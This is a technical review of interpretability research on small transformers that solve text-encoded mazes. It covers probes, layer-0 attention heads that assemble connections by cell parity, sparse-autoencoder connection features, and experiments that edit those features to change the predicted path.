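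Even when the network does use the information, the probe's direction can miss the part that it uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens to probes fitted by least squares. After they divide the activations into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the fact, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a direction along which the activations barely vary can receive a very large weight.

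Suppose a network stores a wall along direction A, where the activation has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.8 with the wall. Along direction B, which no later layer uses, the variance is 0.0001 and the covariance is 0.0005. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 0.2 for A and 5 for B, so it points almost entirely along B. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 moves the activation by 0.2 along B and by only 0.008 along A, where its standard deviation is 2. This edit changes the wall decoded by the probe, but the network behaves as before. With $\lambda/n$ at 0.1, the weights become 0.195 for A and 0.005 for B, and an edit along the probe's direction would change the stored wall.

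Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer for which they could compute the correct output after any edit. The ordinary probe's decoding error was about 40 times smaller than that of a probe with a penalty, but edits along the ordinary probe's direction had almost no effect. Edits along the penalised probe's direction mostly steered the model as intended. They found the same contrast in the language model Llama-2-7B when they tried to change the birth year it gave for a person.

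Testing a probe on new data doesn't reliably show whether it has found a direction the model uses. In Llama, the ordinary probe did much worse on unseen examples, but in the small transformer it still decoded better than the penalised one. A wall probe could therefore score well on unseen mazes without having found a direction the model uses.

It is unclear how far this applies to jirpy. The theory covers probes that predict a continuous quantity by regression, and Emneby and colleagues leave logistic probes, the usual kind for yes-or-no facts, to later work. A threshold of 0.5 would suit a regression on labels of 0 and 1, so the wall probes may be regression probes and therefore vulnerable.

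*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found the same gap between what probes can decode and what the network uses in a very different maze solver. This network has 27 million parameters and solves 30×30 mazes by repeatedly refining two internal states, a high-level one and a low-level one. Its input marks the blocked cells explicitly, so finding the walls in its activations is less of an achievement than in jirpy. But linear probes on the final high-level state also predicted whether the network's path validly joined start and goal, with 95.7 per cent accuracy.

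Rodrigues and Kang then deleted the probes' directions from the states, which did almost no damage and no more than deleting random directions. By contrast, zeroing the whole high-level state at every step cut the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points. A network can store a fact along several directions, though, so deleting one may leave enough behind for the network to use. The probes also could not be used to tell which state carried the unfinished route. They could decode path facts from both, but replacing the low-level state with one from another maze destroyed 43 to 56 per cent of the valid paths from the fifth of 16 steps onwards, while replacing the high-level state did little until the last step.

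For the text-based maze models, the equivalent test is to shift the residual stream along a wall probe's direction and check whether the path changes to match. The 2023 poster listed the causal role of the representations as an open question. Spies and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one, wrote that the previous work struggled to intervene on the features its probes identified and did not isolate any causal ones. The probes followed a method that had worked on a transformer trained on the board game Othello, where editing the decoded board changed the model's moves.

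The models may still use their internal maze even though the edits failed. An edit at the path marker doesn't change the connections stored at the semicolons in the adjacency list, so it could fail if the path tokens read connections from there. An edit can also fail because a probe's direction mixes what the network uses with something else. Spies and colleagues favour this second explanation for models with learned positional encodings. They suspect that these models store each connection as a combination of two features, so pushing along a single probe direction disturbs both.

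## How the first attention layer assembles each connection

The probing experiments found a readable map of the maze at the marker that opens the path, but they don't explain how a network builds this map from a list of separate cell tokens. Spies and colleagues examined the attention heads in layer 0 of Stan and Terry and found some that collect the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them.

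In the 3×3 example, the third connection in the list is (1,2) ↔ (0,2). Position 9 holds (1,2), position 10 the connector, position 11 (0,2) and position 12 the semicolon. Before layer 0, the vector at position 12 contains no information about the maze, since every connection ends in the same semicolon token. The heads then add information copied from position 11, one token back, and position 9, three tokens back, so the vector reflects both (0,2) and (1,2). The same two distances apply at every semicolon.

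A network could also collect the pair at the second cell, one token before the semicolon, because both cells are already available there. The semicolon is probably more convenient because it occurs only at the end of a connection, whereas cell tokens also appear as the first cell of a connection, as endpoints and in the path. The 2025 paper on the maze library by Ivanitskiy and colleagues cites the work on Stan and Terry in suggesting that transformers may use separator tokens for reasoning steps.

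*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar first step in a transformer trained to find paths through trees. That model also gathers the tokens of each edge (a link between two points of the tree) at a single position.

### Even and odd cells

Heads are numbered from zero, so L0H3 is the fourth head of layer 0. In Stan, three of the eight layer-0 heads (L0H3, L0H5 and L0H7) attend from each semicolon to the token one or three positions back, and the other five show no similar pattern. In Terry, all four layer-0 heads do this. Spies and colleagues show these patterns on single mazes but report that the patterns are typical of every input they examined.

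The simplest arrangement would be for one head always to copy the cell one back and for another always to copy the cell three back. But a connection has no direction, and by default the code in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.maze* shuffles the two cells within each connection. If heads A and B divided the work by position, (1,2) ↔ (0,2) would produce

$$W_{OV}^{A}\, t_{(0,2)} + W_{OV}^{B}\, t_{(1,2)}$$

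where $t_c$ is the embedding of cell $c$. The same connection written as (0,2) ↔ (1,2) would produce

$$W_{OV}^{A}\, t_{(1,2)} + W_{OV}^{B}\, t_{(0,2)}$$

Unless the two heads copy in the same way, these vectors differ, and later layers would have to learn to treat them as equivalent.

Stan's heads instead divide the cells by parity. L0H3 attends mostly to even cells, where row plus column is even, and L0H7 attends mostly to odd cells. Neighbouring cells always have opposite parity, so every connection has one even cell and one odd cell. If L0H3 attends to the even cell and L0H7 to the odd one, they never attend to the same cell, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the cells in the text.

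Heads that followed this rule perfectly would attend as follows in the first four connections of the example:

| Semicolon position | Connection | L0H3 (even cell) | L0H7 (odd cell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1,1) ↔ (2,1) | (1,1), three back | (2,1), one back |
| 8 | (0,1) ↔ (0,0) | (0,0), one back | (0,1), three back |
| 12 | (1,2) ↔ (0,2) | (0,2), one back | (1,2), three back |
| 16 | (1,0) ↔ (2,0) | (2,0), one back | (1,0), three back |

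The attention patterns of the real heads complement each other in this way. L0H5 also favours odd cells, but less consistently. It more often splits its attention between the two positions, and at some semicolons it attends to the odd cell when L0H7 does not.

A single head that attended equally to both cells would also produce the same vector for either order, so the parity split is not the only solution. It isn't known why Stan learned this one.

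### How the QK part produces the pattern

To follow the rule, a head needs to favour the right cells and the right positions. Because Stan adds a position vector $p$ to each token's embedding $t$, the score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is

$$(t_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(t_j + p_j)$$

This expands into four terms: one between the two tokens, one between the two positions, and two that mix a token with a position. Spies and colleagues calculated the first two directly from the weights.

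The token term is the dot product of L0H3's query for each token with its key for every other token. The row for the semicolon's query had by far the largest pattern. When that row's products with the cells' keys are arranged on the lattice, they show the parity pattern, which accounts for L0H3's attention to even cells. The corresponding products for L0H5 and L0H7 favour odd cells.

For the position term, they repeated the calculation with L0H3's queries and keys for the position vectors. Every fourth row contained a pair of strong positive products, and these pairs formed an approximately diagonal band. They conclude that this band probably produces the one-or-three-back pattern.

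A made-up example shows why both terms matter. Suppose that, for a semicolon at position 12, L0H3's position term is 4 for positions 9 and 11 and zero elsewhere, and its token term is 2 for even cells, −2 for odd cells and zero for other tokens. The cell (0,2) at position 11 then scores 6, and (1,2) at position 9 scores 2. These scores translate to attention weights of 93 per cent for (0,2) and 2 per cent for (1,2). With only the position term, each cell would receive 45 per cent. With only the token term, (0,2) would receive 25 per cent, the same as each even cell in the two earlier connections. Reversing the signs of the token term gives L0H7, which puts 93 per cent of its attention on (1,2).

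The two mixed terms could change the real scores, so these calculations do not fully determine Stan's attention. But the patterns in the weights agree with the attention Spies and colleagues observed when they ran the model, which is good evidence that the explanation is broadly right.

### The shift after position 100

The one-or-three-back pattern holds in Stan only up to about position 100. After that, the same heads attend five and seven positions back, where the two cells of the previous connection are.

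Terry shows no such shift, and its rotary encoding makes one unlikely, because a head that learns to attend one or three back does so everywhere in the list. Stan has to get the same behaviour out of a separate vector for each position. Elhage and colleagues explain one way in which this can work. If the position vectors follow sine waves, moving along the text by a fixed number of tokens is equivalent to rotating the vector by a fixed angle, and $W_{QK}$ can include that rotation. For a wave of frequency $\omega$, a head that looks $d$ tokens back would then have a position score proportional to

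$$\cos(\omega\,(i - j - d))$$

which is largest when $j$ is exactly $d$ positions before $i$.

This may explain the shift. A wave that repeats every two tokens, with $d$ = 1, gives the highest score to every token at an odd distance. Counting back from a semicolon, these tokens are exactly the cells. The wave can't distinguish the cells one and three back from those five and seven back, so the head needs a slower wave to favour the nearest pair. If the slower wave were slightly off, attention would shift by one whole connection and still land on cells. But nobody has shown that Stan's position vectors have this form.

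The slower part could well be off beyond position 100, because Stan had little or no training there. A full 5×5 maze has 24 connections, so its last semicolon is at position 96. Stan saw later semicolons in training only if some of its sparse 6×6 mazes had more than 24 connections.

The slip's direct effect looks fairly small, so Stan's failure on mazes with longer lists probably has other causes too, such as the later positions of the endpoints and the path. In a full 6×6 maze, the list has 35 connections and the last semicolon is at position 140. If attention shifted completely after position 100, the semicolon at 104 would collect the 25th connection a second time, and each later semicolon would collect the connection before its own. Only the 35th connection would be missed. The semicolon token itself doesn't indicate which connection it follows, so later layers might not be affected by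 the others being collected one semicolon late.

### What the heads copy

Attention patterns show where a head gets its information but not what the head does with it. If these heads build a representation of connections, their output at a semicolon should be a combination of vectors that identify the two cells. Spies and colleagues tested this by applying each head's $W_{OV}$ matrix to the embedding of every cell. The test is simpler in layer 0 than in later layers because no earlier layer has modified the embeddings.

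In Stan, the lengths of the resulting vectors follow the same parity pattern as the attention. L0H3 writes long vectors for even cells, and L0H5 and L0H7 write long vectors mainly for odd cells. A transformer's architecture doesn't force $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ to favour the same cells, so their agreement in all three heads is strong evidence that the heads specialise by parity. This agreement also makes the split cleaner than the attention weights alone would, because if L0H3 gives a little attention to an odd cell, the vector it copies from that cell is short.

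Length alone doesn't show that the vectors identify the cells. A head that wrote the same long vector for every even cell would produce an identical pattern, but later layers could not distinguish between even cells. The vectors must also point in different directions, so a stronger test is to calculate the full vector that the heads write for each connection and compare it with something learned independently.

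### The vector for a connection

Because heads work in parallel and add their results to the residual stream, their contributions to a semicolon's vector can simply be summed. For a given connection, Spies and colleagues calculated

$$\sum_{h,c} a_c^h\, W_{OV}^h\, t_c$$

Here $h$ runs over L0H3, L0H5 and L0H7, and $c$ runs over the two cells of the connection. The weight $a_c^h$ is the attention that head $h$ directs to cell $c$ from the semicolon after the connection, averaged over 100 examples. The sum therefore has six terms. For (1,2) ↔ (0,2), with the made-up attention weights from above, it is approximately

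$$0.93\, W_{OV}^{\text{L0H3}}\, t_{(0,2)} + 0.93\, W_{OV}^{\text{L0H7}}\, t_{(1,2)}$$

plus two small terms for the cells that these heads mostly ignore, and the two terms from L0H5.

The formula leaves out the position vectors. Stan's heads read a cell's embedding and its position vector together, so they also copy $W_{OV}\, p_j$, which depends on where in the list the connection appears. Terry's heads don't copy a position term, because rotary encoding changes only the queries and keys, not the values.

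For Stan, the calculated vectors closely match features that a sparse autoencoder learned from the model's activations, once an extra component shared by all connections is taken into account. This match is much better evidence than the parity pattern in the lengths, because the autoencoder was trained without information about the heads.

Suppose L0H3 and L0H7 always put their full weight on their own cell and L0H5 did nothing. By the formula, the vector for a connection would then be one part for the even cell plus one for the odd cell. A later head that summed these vectors with equal weights, which is the simplest way to build a map at the path marker, would have the same problem as a linear function of the text. It would get the same total for a two-by-two block whether the two passages run across or down, because both versions contain the same four cells.

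To avoid this, the network must combine the two cells of a connection nonlinearly at their semicolon, before a later head adds connections together. The feed-forward network in layer 0 could do this, since it runs directly after the heads. Let $e$ be 1 if the even cell is (0,0) and $o$ be 1 if the odd cell is (0,1), and let both be zero otherwise. A unit that computes $\max(0,\; e + o - 1)$ outputs 1 only for the connection (0,0) ↔ (0,1), and outputs of this kind remain distinct when a later head adds them up. Spies and colleagues note that the feed-forward network may have contributed to the representations they found. Alternatively, later heads may attend to particular semicolons rather than summing them all, in which case the cells would stay paired without the feed-forward network.

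### Terry's less orderly heads

The evidence for Terry is weaker. All four of its layer-0 heads attend one or three positions back, and at every semicolon at least one of them does so strongly, so Terry does gather its connections at the semicolons. But each head's role is unclear. The lengths of Terry's copied vectors show no parity pattern across the whole lattice. At most, they suggest that each head specialises in even or odd cells within certain regions of the maze. Spies and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs one at a time, which notably affected the representation of connections but again revealed no clear division of labour.

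An untidy division of work doesn't imply that the result is untidy. Later layers read only the sum of what the heads write, and many different sets of heads produce the same sum. If two heads attend equally to a cell, for instance, one can add a matrix $D$ to its $W_{OV}$ and the other can subtract it, and the total stays the same:

$$a\,(W_{OV}^{1} + D)\,t_c + a\,(W_{OV}^{2} - D)\,t_c = a\,(W_{OV}^{1} + W_{OV}^{2})\,t_c$$

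Each head may then look strange on its own, even though the two together copy the cell perfectly. Training rewards accurate predictions and does not directly favor the version that researchers find easier to interpret.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports similar freedom in how heads divide the work, in transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. The correct computation for each process was known exactly, and training constrained only the heads' combined contribution to it. Some heads specialised in one process, some worked with others on the same process, and some contributed to several at once. The arrangement depended partly on how many heads were available. This may be relevant here because Stan has five layer-0 heads free for other work and Terry has none.

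Language models may also spread computations across heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention matrices into smaller components and finds that most of the query and key components have nonzero weights in every head. This is weak evidence of shared computation, as the paper acknowledges, because a nonzero weight may have little effect.

So it would make more sense to analyse Terry's four heads together than to look for a role for each. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* proposes a measure, effective subspace attention, that combines the heads' attention patterns with what they copy. It recovers clear contributions in cases where the individual attention maps are unreadable. Such a measure could show whether Terry's four heads together treat the two cells of a connection the same way regardless of their order in the text.

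## Sparse-autoencoder features that stand for connections

The analysis of the attention heads strongly suggests that, by the end of layer 0, the vector at each semicolon contains information about both cells of the connection just before it. It doesn't show how the vector's 512 numbers encode that information. Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out, partly because earlier attempts to edit a model's representation of the maze through linear probes had failed.

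### Training the autoencoders

Spies and colleagues trained one autoencoder on Stan and another on Terry. Both take the residual stream after layer 0 as input, which includes the output of the feed-forward network as well as that of the attention heads. Each autoencoder has 2,048 features, far more than the 84 possible connections on a 7×7 lattice. Training took about a million steps with a batch size of 1,024. They chose their settings after a sweep over autoencoders for layers 2 to 4 of Terry, where the trends were similar across layers.

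The sparsity penalty pushes feature strengths towards zero, and some features never recover. If a feature's value before the $\max(0, \cdot)$ step is negative on every input, its strength is always zero, and so is the gradient that training would use to change it. Researchers call such features dead. Spies and colleagues dealt with them using ghost gradients, a method that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced in January of that year. It adds a term to the loss:

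1. Compute the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.
2. Run the autoencoder again with only the dead features, replacing $\max(0, z)$ with $e^z$.
3. Scale the output to half the length of the unreconstructed part, and measure the squared difference between the two.
4. Rescale this difference to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

At $z$ = −3, for instance, $\max(0, z)$ has a value and slope of 0, whereas $e^z$ has a value and slope of about 0.05. The dead feature therefore receives a small gradient that trains it to reconstruct whatever the live features have missed.

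Anthropic reported in February that ghost gradients helped greatly on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones, and in March that they gave no meaningful benefit after other improvements to training. These results don't count against the maze autoencoders, since ghost gradients only help keep more features in use.

### How well the autoencoders fit

| | Terry | Stan |
|---|---|---|
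| Active features per token | 20.9 | 28.4 |
| Sum of feature strengths per token | 10.7 | 9.53 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.000287 | 0.000635 |
| Token error, original activations | 8.18 | 6.35 |
| Token error, reconstructed activations | 8.18 | 6.35 |
| Token error, activations set to zero | 8.52 | 8.61 |

Only about 1 per cent of the features are active on an average token. For comparison, Anthropic's March update discusses autoencoders for an Othello model that used roughly 60 to 100 active features to describe vectors of only 128 numbers. In Anthropic's experience, features in such dense autoencoders tend to respond to several unrelated things when weakly active.

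To test whether the features capture the information the models use, Spies and colleagues replaced the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions during the forward pass. The token error stayed the same to two decimal places in both models. They conclude that the autoencoders capture all the relevant information in the residual stream.

For Stan, this is good evidence. Setting the activations to zero raised the error from 6.35 to 8.61, so the measure does respond when the model loses its information about the maze. For Terry, the same change raised the error only from 8.18 to 8.52, or 4 per cent, even though it leaves the later layers with no information about the maze. A measure that changes so little when that information is lost can't reveal much about the quality of a reconstruction. The gap is much wider in a large language model. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp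 Team*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss of GPT-2 XL from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeros raised it above 10.

The measure is probably so insensitive because it averages over many tokens that the models never learned to predict, such as those of the shuffled adjacency list, and these outweigh the few path tokens that depend on the maze. The size of the errors supports this explanation. The maze vocabulary has about 60 tokens (49 cells, plus markers and separators), so if the token error is the usual cross-entropy, a model that assigned every token the same probability would score ln 60, or about 4.1. Stan and Terry both score worse than that, yet models that solve about 95 per cent of mazes can't be that bad at predicting paths. An average over the path tokens alone would be a better test.

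Even a near-perfect reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features that the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost exclusively the most common ones.

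The maze autoencoders had an easier task. They have 4 features per dimension instead of 32, and Spies and colleagues note that all connections are about equally likely to appear in a maze, so there should be no long tail of rare ones to miss. Equal frequency doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will find them, though. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the directions equally common, the same three types of autoencoder recovered almost none of them. The four types they tested didn't include the older one that Spies and colleagues used. But researchers know exactly which connections each maze contains, so they can check the maze features directly.

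### Finding the connection features

Spies and colleagues first compared the active features in mazes with and without a given connection. This identified the relevant features for some connections but not others. The relevant features didn't all change by the same amount, so the size of a change was a poor guide to a feature's importance. Many other features also changed, including some related to the path. In the 3×3 example, removing (1,2) ↔ (1,1) cuts the origin off from the target, so no maze without that connection can have the same path.

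Connections also depend on one another. For example, every full maze without (0,0) ↔ (0,1) contains (0,0) ↔ (1,0), so the feature for (0,0) ↔ (1,0) would show up in the comparison as though it were relevant to (0,0) ↔ (0,1).

Spies and colleagues then switched to decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one number with a threshold. To build a tree, a program tries every number and many thresholds, keeps the question that best separates the two classes, and repeats the process on each side of the split. For each connection, they trained a tree to predict whether the connection was present from the feature strengths at the semicolon. They used 10,000 examples per tree, half with the connection and half without.

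The decision tree avoids both problems with the earlier comparison. It needs only a threshold that separates the classes, so a feature that changes by a small but consistent amount is as useful as one that changes a lot. Its input comes from a single semicolon, which excludes features that are active only in the path. The finished tree also shows which features it uses. In Terry, feature 250 stands for (1,2) ↔ (1,3), so a tree for that connection may need only a threshold on feature 250.

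An absent connection has no semicolon of its own, so the examples without a given connection presumably come from semicolons that follow other connections. If so, the trees learned to identify the connection the network had just read, and a feature such as 250 is active at one semicolon rather than throughout the maze. The autoencoders' map is therefore spread along the adjacency list, with one connection at each semicolon, whereas Ivanitskiy and colleagues decoded their map from a single token.

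An accurate tree is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random directions with no special relation to the connections could also produce one. Suppose every connection left one fixed vector at its semicolon, and the trained features were replaced with 2,048 random directions. Each of the 84 connections would score highest on about 24 of them, and a threshold just below the top score would isolate it perfectly. Real vectors vary, for instance with the other connections already in the list, which would blur some of these separations. Still, a fair test would compare the trees with trees trained on random directions.

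Korznikov and colleagues recommend baselines of this kind. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, they trained autoencoders while holding either the feature directions or the patterns of activation at or near random values. These scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Nobody has published such a baseline for the maze models. A connection's feature is almost always exactly zero at the semicolons of other connections, which favours the trained features, because a random direction would give many of those semicolons positive scores.

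### One feature in Terry, two in Stan

In Terry, a single feature almost perfectly indicates whether a given connection is present. The inputs that most strongly activate the feature for (4,4) ↔ (4,5) all have that connection just before the semicolon. The feature's strength reaches 4.7, compared with about 0.5 for an average active feature in Terry. Such a clear match between features and connections is a little surprising, given how hard it is to assign separate roles to Terry's attention heads.

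In Stan, the trees used two features for each connection. One is specific to the connection, like those in Terry. For (4,4) ↔ (4,5), its strength reaches 12.0, and it is active whichever cell the text lists first. The other, feature 1422, appears in the trees for every connection. Spies and colleagues describe it as a somewhat generic "semicolon" feature and call the combination a compositional code. They found the same code with a second autoencoder trained on Stan, although autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features.

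It isn't obvious why a tree would need feature 1422. If the feature were equally strong at every semicolon, it couldn't help distinguish one connection from another. Either its strength varies between semicolons in a way that helps identify the connection, or some of the examples without the connection come from tokens other than semicolons. The inputs that activate it most strongly don't show which explanation is right, and Spies and colleagues say that these inputs have a less obvious trend than those for the specific features.

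One proposed explanation for the code is that Stan doesn't fully separate a token's position from its information about the maze. This is plausible because Stan's heads copy position information to the semicolon along with the cells, whereas Terry's heads copy only the cells.

The two-feature code could also explain why steering along one probe direction failed in models with learned positional encodings, because that direction may combine the specific feature with the generic one. Suppose a semicolon normally has a generic strength of 5, and the probe's direction is 0.8 parts specific and 0.6 parts generic. Pushing the vector by 10 along this direction raises the specific strength from 0 to 8, as intended, but also raises the generic strength from 5 to 11. Later layers then receive a vector unlike any that occurred in training. Pushing by 10 the other way, to remove a connection, would lower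 the generic strength from 5 to −1.

An autoencoder lets researchers change the specific feature without changing the generic one. The explanation is reasonable, but Spies and colleagues didn't test it directly. If it is right, steering along a probe direction should work much better in Terry than in Stan.

### Does the network treat a connection as one unit?

Training an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty can produce one feature per connection even if the network stores the connection's two cells separately. Suppose the heads write a vector of length 1 for each cell at the semicolon, and the two vectors are at right angles. The autoencoder could reconstruct their sum exactly with two cell features of strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ, or with one feature pointing along the sum with a strength of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the single feature. The autoencoder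 has 2,048 features, which is more than enough for one per connection.

The autoencoder can also do the combining itself. Its $\max(0, \cdot)$ step lets a feature stay at zero when only one of its two cells is present and become active when both are. Finding single features for connections in Terry therefore doesn't show that its later layers treat a connection as one unit. The claim that the semicolon represents the connection is unaffected, because two neighbouring cells at one semicolon identify it completely. But adding the connections up into a map later, at the path marker, seems to require that the network itself has combined the cells.

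### The features that are hard to interpret

If one or two features describe the connection, about 20 others must be active on an average token. Spies and colleagues found the same kinds of other features in both models. The most common kind, which includes feature 32 in Terry and feature 2 in Stan, is more spread out and harder to interpret than the connection features. Spies and colleagues suggest that a stronger sparsity penalty might suppress it.

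Decision trees that predict connections from features reveal little about these other features, because the trees leave out any feature that doesn't improve their predictions. Trees that predict each feature from the maze's connections would cover them. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) took this approach with a transformer trained on 6×6 Othello, predicting each feature from facts about the game. Zhang scored each tree with F1, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The share of the autoencoder's features whose trees scored above 0.99 was 35.8 per cent in the first layer but only 6.8 per cent in the last.

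An equivalent analysis of Terry would predict each of the 2,048 features from the list of connections, the current token, its position and the endpoints. This would show how much of layer 0 represents the maze's layout. Current evidence shows that the connection features exist, but most of the features active on a typical token remain unexplained.

### Comparing the features with what the heads write

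Spies and colleagues ran two experiments to check the features against their analysis of the attention heads. In the first, they compared the autoencoder's vector for each connection in Stan with the vector calculated from the weights and average attention of L0H3, L0H5 and L0H7. They used cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

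To get a close match between the two, they had to take feature 1422 into account. They represented each connection by the vector of its specific feature minus 0.6 times the vector of the generic one:

$$d_{\text{specific}} - 0.6\, d_{1422}$$

Feature 1422 may have a negative sign because the autoencoder included part of the shared semicolon component in every specific feature, since training favors using one feature over two. Subtracting some of feature 1422, the generic feature, would then leave the part that comes from the cells. For example, suppose the heads write (1, 0) for a connection, the specific feature is (0.8, 0.6) and the generic one is (0, 1). Subtracting 0.6 times the generic feature from the specific one raises its similarity to what the heads write from 0.8 to 1.

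Spies and colleagues chose the weight of −0.6 because it gave the highest similarity, which is also the quantity they report. The reported similarity is therefore somewhat too high, and it isn't independent evidence that feature 1422 is part of the code. The bias is limited because a single weight applies to every connection. Subtracting the same vector from all the specific features can remove something they share, but it can't match each feature to its own pair of cells. Fitting the weight on half of the connections and measuring the similarity on the other half would have removed the problem.

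If the cell vectors are equally long and at right angles, the vectors for two connections that share a cell have a similarity of 0.5. A feature for (1,2) ↔ (0,2) should therefore partly resemble the heads' vector for (1,2) ↔ (1,1), but its similarity should be clearly highest for the right connection.

### Patching the heads

Spies and colleagues point out two further weaknesses of cosine similarity. A feature's direction might differ somewhat from the direction that the heads write, even if both represent the same connection. The autoencoder also reads the residual stream after the feed-forward network, which may have altered the representation. They therefore ran a second experiment that follows the computation from the heads to the features.

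At the semicolon after a connection, the researchers replaced one head's output with that head's average output over 500 examples without the connection. They then ran the rest of layer 0 as usual and measured how much the strength of the connection's feature changed. If the head supplies part of the information about the connection, this replacement should weaken the feature.

In Stan, the features responded to the heads that the earlier analysis had picked out. Each head also covered the same part of the lattice as in the analysis of what the heads copy. This experiment measures only the strength of the specific features and does not depend on the fitted weight, so it is the better evidence that the features and the heads belong to the same mechanism.

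The results show which features each head affects most, but not which heads matter most. Spies and colleagues scaled the effects separately for each head, setting its largest effect on any feature to 100 per cent, so even a head that barely influenced the features would reach 100 per cent on one of them. The size of an effect also depends on the threshold in the autoencoder. Suppose a feature's strength is $\max(0,\; e + o - 1)$, where $e$ and $o$ are the contributions of the even and odd cells and both are normally 1. Removing either contribution reduces the strength from 1 to 0, so each head appears responsible for the whole feature.

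In Terry, the same experiment confirms that the layer-0 heads help produce the connection features, although each head's role remains unclear. No comparison of directions for Terry is as convincing as the one for Stan.

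## Changing the predicted path by editing features

Spies and colleagues edited the connection features to test whether the five layers after layer 0 use them, which neither the decision trees nor the patching experiment had shown. They switched on the feature for a connection that a maze lacked, or switched off the feature for one that it had, and checked whether the model then wrote the correct path for the altered maze.

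### The procedure

The edit happens in the residual stream after layer 0, where Spies and colleagues trained their autoencoders. For a connection with feature $k$, the steps are:

1. Give the model the text of the maze, up to and including the marker that opens the path, and run layer 0.
2. Encode the vector at each position into 2,048 feature strengths.
3. At every semicolon, change the strength of feature $k$. To add the connection, use the largest value that the feature reached in a small set of mazes. To remove the connection, use zero.
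4. Decode the strengths into vectors of 512 numbers and substitute these for the original vectors.
5. Run the other five layers and let the model write the path as in an ordinary rollout, with the same edit for every new token.

Because decoding is linear, changing one strength moves the decoded vector along one direction. If the old strength is $f_k$, the new one is $s$ and the feature's direction is $d_k$, the vector at a semicolon changes by

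$$(s - f_k)\, d_k$$

At a semicolon that follows some other connection, $f_k$ is almost always exactly zero, so adding a connection amounts to adding $s\,d_k$.

Spies and colleagues edited the feature at every semicolon because a connection missing from the text has no semicolon of its own. When they removed a connection, editing the feature only at that connection's semicolon gave nearly the same result as editing it at all of them, since the feature was already zero at the others.

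The autoencoder's unedited reconstruction does not change the models' behaviour, so any change in the path after an edit comes from the edit rather than from the autoencoder's small errors.

### Adding a passage to the 3×3 maze

In the 3×3 example, the path from (0,0) to (2,0) takes six steps because there is a wall between (0,0) and (1,0). The feature for (0,0) ↔ (1,0) should therefore be zero at all eight semicolons. Adding the passage means setting this feature to, say, 4.7 at each semicolon, the highest strength that Terry's feature for (4,4) ↔ (4,5) reached.

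The text still lists the same eight connections. But if the later layers take the maze's layout from the features, the maze they use now has two ways out of (0,0), and the shorter path is (0,0), (1,0), (2,0). The first step of that path goes through a wall in the original maze.

Spies and colleagues show a real case of this in Terry, where feature 250 represents the passage (1,2) ↔ (1,3). Terry solved the maze as written when given the unedited reconstruction, but when feature 250 was switched on, it changed its path as though the passage existed.

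Adding a passage doesn't always change the answer. A new passage in a tree closes exactly one loop, and the shortest path changes only if the old path ran along more than half of that loop. The 3×3 maze has four walls between neighbouring cells, and opening each of them has a different effect:

| Added connection | Part of the loop on the old path | Shortest path from (0,0) to (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
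| (0,0) ↔ (1,0) | 5 of 6 passages | (0,0) (1,0) (2,0) |
| (0,1) ↔ (1,1) | 3 of 4 | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0) |
| (2,0) ↔ (2,1) | 2 of 4 | old path, tied with one through (2,1) |
| (2,1) ↔ (2,2) | 1 of 4 | old path |

If the edited maze has the same shortest path as the original, an edit that had no effect on the model would look like a success. Only mazes whose shortest path changes can test the features, and presumably Spies and colleagues used only those.

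### Why removal needs a maze with a loop

A removal experiment can't use a maze that is a tree. If the removed connection is on the path, the target becomes unreachable and there is no correct answer to compare with the model's output. If it is off the path, the correct answer stays the same. The maze therefore needs an extra connection whose removal leaves a detour.

If the text in the 3×3 example listed (0,0) ↔ (1,0) as a ninth connection, the model should take the short path. Setting the feature for that connection to zero should then make the model take the longer, six-step path.

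Such inputs differ from the mazes Stan and Terry were trained on, which had no loops. The extra connection also makes the adjacency list four tokens longer. If the original maze already has as many connections as any training maze, the list is longer than any in training.

### Results for Terry and Stan

Spies and colleagues tested edits to each connection feature on 200 examples. They scored only examples in which the model's original prediction was correct, and counted an edit as accurate if the model then acted in accordance with it. With 200 examples, the margin of error for a single connection is about 7 percentage points either way, and pooling the connections makes it much smaller. Sampling error therefore matters much less than what the edits measure.

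Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, switching on the specific feature for a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases, and every removal failed.

Stan's failed removals, however, are weak evidence about removal. Stan can't solve mazes with more connections than it saw in training, so it already failed on the inputs that contained the connection to be removed. If scoring includes only mazes that the model solved before the edit, there should have been almost none to score. The comparison between adding and removing therefore depends on Terry's results.

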